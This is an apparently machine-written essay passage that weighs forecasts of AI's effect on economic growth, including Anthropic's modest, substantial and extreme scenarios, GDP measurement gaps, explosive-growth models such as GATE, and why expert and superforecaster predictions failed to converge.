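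Firms in one industry, technology, are already investing well ahead of their revenue. According to Wachter and Wachter's *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition*, the five largest American technology companies spent $380 billion on equipment and buildings in 2025, and forecasts for 2026 are about double that. These companies risk bankruptcy unless their profits grow to match. Their spending is evidence that investors will bet on future demand, but even the 2026 forecast equals only about 2.5 per cent of American output.

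### What GDP leaves out

Growth could also be faster than official figures suggest. The IMF's *AI Can Lift Global Growth* (2026) describes errors in both directions. GDP includes the huge spending on data centres immediately, which can overstate AI's initial contribution. But companies often record the cost of training models and preparing data as a running expense, which statisticians subtract from the value of their output. If a company pays $100 million for computing to train a model, GDP would be $100 million higher if statisticians treated the payment as investment instead.

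GDP also misses much of what people do for themselves. Suppose someone gets free tax advice from a chatbot instead of paying $200 for it, and spends the money on a train trip. Total spending is unchanged, but the person now has both the advice and the trip. Coyle and Poquiz (2025), in *Making AI Count*, expect gaps like this to make a transformation of the economy hard to see in current statistics.

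These gaps make GDP a poor measure of how much AI improves people's lives. They matter less for testing whether machines are multiplying, because electricity use and the number of working robots do not depend on how statisticians treat prices.

### Anthropic's three scenarios

Korinek, Jones and colleagues (2026), in *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, model the American economy up to 2030 for Anthropic. They describe AI progress mainly with three numbers: the share of the economy's tasks that AI can affect (*m*), how often people actually use it for those tasks (*d*), and the productivity gain each time (*a*, measured as a natural logarithm). The approximate rise in total factor productivity is

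*0.6 · m · d · a*

where 0.6 is workers' share of income. This is Hulten's rule again. In the middle scenario, *m* is 0.3, *d* is 0.4 and *a* is 0.45, which gives about 3 per cent.

Output rises by more than that, 8.3 per cent, because automated tasks need equipment. The economy has 14 per cent more capital than it would have had without AI, which adds over 5 per cent to output. A small rise in unemployment slightly reduces the gain.

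| In 2030 | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks AI can affect (*m*) | 20% | 30% | 50% |
| How often people use it for them (*d*) | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| Share of all work done with AI (*m · d*) | 4% | 12% | 30% |
| Productivity gain on that work | 35% | 57% | 123% |
| Output compared with no AI | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32.4% |
| Growth over the previous year | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% |
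| Workers' share of income | 59.4% | 56.1% | 45.2% |
| Unemployment | 3.9% | 4.6% | 11.9% |

The paper does not assign probabilities to the scenarios. All three start from an estimate that AI was involved in about 1.4 per cent of work in mid-2026. That share has to roughly triple by 2030 in the modest scenario and rise about 21-fold in the extreme one. The substantial scenario is close to the baseline that Moll and Imas suggest.

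The paper reports growth as a change in logarithms, so 15.4 per cent is about 16.6 per cent in ordinary terms. An economy growing at that rate becomes ten times as large in 15 years, and the rate would be enough for MacAskill's side to win the bet. But growth this fast in 2030 need not last. In the model, AI affects only mental work, which makes up about 62 per cent of tasks. Much of the growth comes from AI spreading through that work within a few years, and this source of growth ends once AI has spread.

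Output in the extreme scenario also depends on investment. It ends up 21 per cent above the path without AI if the supply of capital responds weakly to higher returns, and 43 per cent above it if investors supply any amount of capital at the usual return. Total pay is almost the same as without AI, so nearly all the extra income goes to owners of capital. Imas worries about demand in this situation, but the model does not include any way for weak demand to reduce output.

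Even in the extreme scenario, AI's effect on research makes the economy's stock of ideas only 0.6 per cent larger in 2030 than it would have been without AI. This only weakly supports premise 6 of the optimisation view, because new ideas do not improve AI in the model. Korinek and colleagues instead include any gains from recursive self-improvement in the productivity numbers they choose at the start. They call their estimate of the research effect a likely lower bound.

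Anthropic's *What will our economic future look like?*, a public guide to the model, lists criticisms from economists who read a draft. Some considered the extreme scenario a thought experiment, while others thought the modest one understated what was already visible. The model leaves out rapid progress in robotics, which is the main reason it stops at 2030.

### What the public expects

For the same paper, Anthropic surveyed 10,980 American adults in August 2026. Of these, 39 per cent expected AI to be able to make a Nobel-level scientific discovery by 2030, and 40 per cent said it never would. About 30 per cent thought AI would save no time even on tasks that suited it, while 49 per cent expected it to at least halve the time.

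Korinek and colleagues put each person's answers into the model. The median result was output 8.6 per cent above the path without AI and growth of 5.3 per cent in 2030, close to the substantial scenario. This result covers only the 3,259 people who answered all five questions, and they may differ from those who were unsure.

They did not forecast growth themselves. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* describes another survey, in which 401 members of the public forecast growth directly. Their median forecast was 2.5 per cent. The surveys took place at least five months apart, so opinions may have changed, but many people probably hold views about AI that imply faster growth than they would predict if asked.

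### Workers an economy can build

The case for explosive growth starts from the economy without human workers described earlier. If AI and robots could do all the work, an economy could expand its workforce by building more of them, so a shortage of people would no longer limit growth. Tom Davidson made this argument in a 2021 report for the funder Open Philanthropy, and Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu developed it in 2023.

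In their kind of model, once human labour is no longer necessary, output is

*Y = A · K^α*

where *K* now includes AI workers as well as machines. If α is 1, doubling *K* doubles output, and growth can continue at a constant high rate. The Foundation for American Innovation objects that this is a knife edge. If α is even slightly below 1, for example because land is scarce, each doubling of capital adds proportionally less and growth fades.

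Erdil and Besiroglu answer that a larger economy can also pay for more research, which raises *A*. An estimate from past research implies that doubling research effort eventually multiplies *A* by 2^0.32, or about 1.25. Doubling the number of machines and AI workers, including researchers, then multiplies output by 2^(α+0.32). Growth accelerates if α is above 0.68. At α = 0.9, each doubling multiplies output by 2.33, but at α = 0.6 by only 1.89, and growth slows.

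This is a good answer to the knife-edge objection, because α no longer has to be exactly 1. Its weakness is that "eventually" could be a long time. Korinek and colleagues use a similar estimate and note that the gains from extra research take decades to build up. The Foundation for American Innovation also doubts that the figure of 0.32 would hold if the number of AI researchers increased enormously. It adds that ideas for making pizza don't necessarily help with making hamburgers, so a breakthrough in one industry may do little for the rest. General-purpose AI workers could switch from pizza to hamburgers when people had enough pizza, but they might have to solve many of the production problems again.

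Automating production may matter more for growth than automating research. In *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, Trammell and Korinek (2023) review many models and find that fully automating production would dramatically raise growth on its own. Automating research would speed up the change but might not be enough to cause it. This weakens Moll and Imas's claim that all five of their assumptions must hold, since the fifth may be unnecessary. It also suggests that a self-improving AI confined to data centres might transform science without causing explosive economic growth until it could run factories that build more factories.

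Epoch AI, a research organisation, built these ideas into a simulation called GATE. According to its *AI and explosive growth redux*, growth may exceed 20 per cent a year when AI has automated only 30 per cent of useful tasks, while growth above 30 per cent requires automating about 50 to 70 per cent of them. In Anthropic's extreme scenario, AI is involved in 30 per cent of work and growth is about 16.6 per cent. The two measures of AI's share of work are defined differently, but the comparison suggests that much of the disagreement is about how soon AI will do that much of the work.

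GATE is less convincing about timing. With its standard settings, it predicts 30 per cent annual growth by 2035. It also implies that the world should have invested about $25 trillion in AI in 2025, more than 60 times what the five big technology companies spent on all their equipment and buildings. Either investors are missing a huge opportunity or the model leaves out risks and delays that they take seriously. Erdil, its lead author, said he did not personally expect American growth to average 30 per cent over the next ten years.

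### How low forecasts get their results

Cunningham's *Forecasts of AI & Economic Growth* (2025) lists 14 forecasts made between 2023 and 2025. In twelve of them, AI adds between 0.07 (Acemoglu) and 2.8 percentage points to annual growth. The other two are GATE and a paper by Korinek and Donghyun Suh, in which growth reaches about 18 per cent if AI can do all work within 20 years.

Most of the forecasts predict low growth, but their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because several of them adapt Acemoglu's calculation, which uses Hulten's rule. The Penn Wharton Budget Model, a research group that expects AI to add about 0.15 points a year, warns that its estimate excludes better and entirely new products. Such forecasts are useful estimates of what AI could achieve by refining existing work, but they cannot show that AI will mainly do this, because they assume it.

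The high forecasts, by contrast, assume extensive automation. Korinek and Suh work out what would follow from full automation, so their result is not evidence that it will happen. Forecasts also cover different periods. AI could add little to growth up to 2030 and a great deal in the 2040s, so the lowest and highest forecasts do not always contradict each other.

### Experts who did not converge

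Asterisk's *Why can’t technologists and economists agree on AI?* (2026) describes a tournament that the Forecasting Research Institute held in 2022 for 80 AI experts and 89 superforecasters, people with an unusually accurate record of predicting events. One question was how likely the world economy was to grow by more than 15 per cent in a single year before 2100. The median superforecaster put the probability at 5 per cent, and the median AI expert put it at 25 per cent.

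Participants then read one another's arguments, and could win rewards for predicting what the other group would say. The AI experts' median stayed at 25 per cent, while the superforecasters' fell to 2.5 per cent. In a follow-up, 22 people who disagreed about AI each spent 20 to 80 hours over two months learning to summarise the other side's case to that side's satisfaction, but their forecasts did not converge either.

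The institute's newer survey ran from October 2025 to February 2026 and included 69 economists, 52 AI specialists and 38 accurate forecasters. The median forecast in every group was growth of 2.5 per cent a year by 2030. Experts expected growth of only around 4 per cent even in a scenario where AI progresses rapidly and surpasses people at many mental and physical tasks. AI's mathematical discoveries later in 2026 might make that scenario seem more likely, but they are little reason to change the growth forecast for it.

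### Do the two sides start from different beliefs?

The *Asterisk* essay, by a sceptic of explosive growth, argues that the two sides fail to persuade each other because the available arguments are weak evidence. Economic models produce explosive growth under some assumptions and ordinary growth under others. People therefore fall back on the beliefs they started with, which come from a lifetime of evidence that has almost nothing to do with AI.

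Probability theory supports part of this explanation. Suppose both sides see evidence that is twice as likely if explosive growth is coming as if it is not. Someone who had put the chance of explosive growth at 25 per cent should raise it to 40 per cent, and someone who had put it at 2.5 per cent should raise it to about 5 per cent. They would still disagree, though both had reasoned correctly. To move from 2.5 to 25 per cent, the second person would need evidence 13 times as likely if explosive growth is coming as if it is not.

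But different starting beliefs do not fully explain the tournament's results. When the superforecasters lowered their forecast from 5 to 2.5 per cent, they in effect judged what they had learned to be about twice as likely if there would be no explosion as if there would be one. If the AI experts had read the same evidence in the same way, their median would have fallen from 25 to about 14 per cent. It did not move, so the groups probably also disagreed about what the arguments showed.

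Moll and Imas suggest that AI insiders extrapolate from their own surroundings, where change is fast, or have motives for believing in high growth. Economists may make a similar mistake when they extrapolate from 150 years of steady American growth. People's beliefs also influence which profession they choose, so someone who expects AI to transform the world is more likely to become an AI expert.

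Better evidence could still reduce the disagreement. In Anthropic's model, almost all the difference in output between the scenarios appears after 2027, so growth figures before then will do little to resolve it. The share of work done with AI should be more informative, because it has to rise much faster in the extreme scenario than in the modest one.
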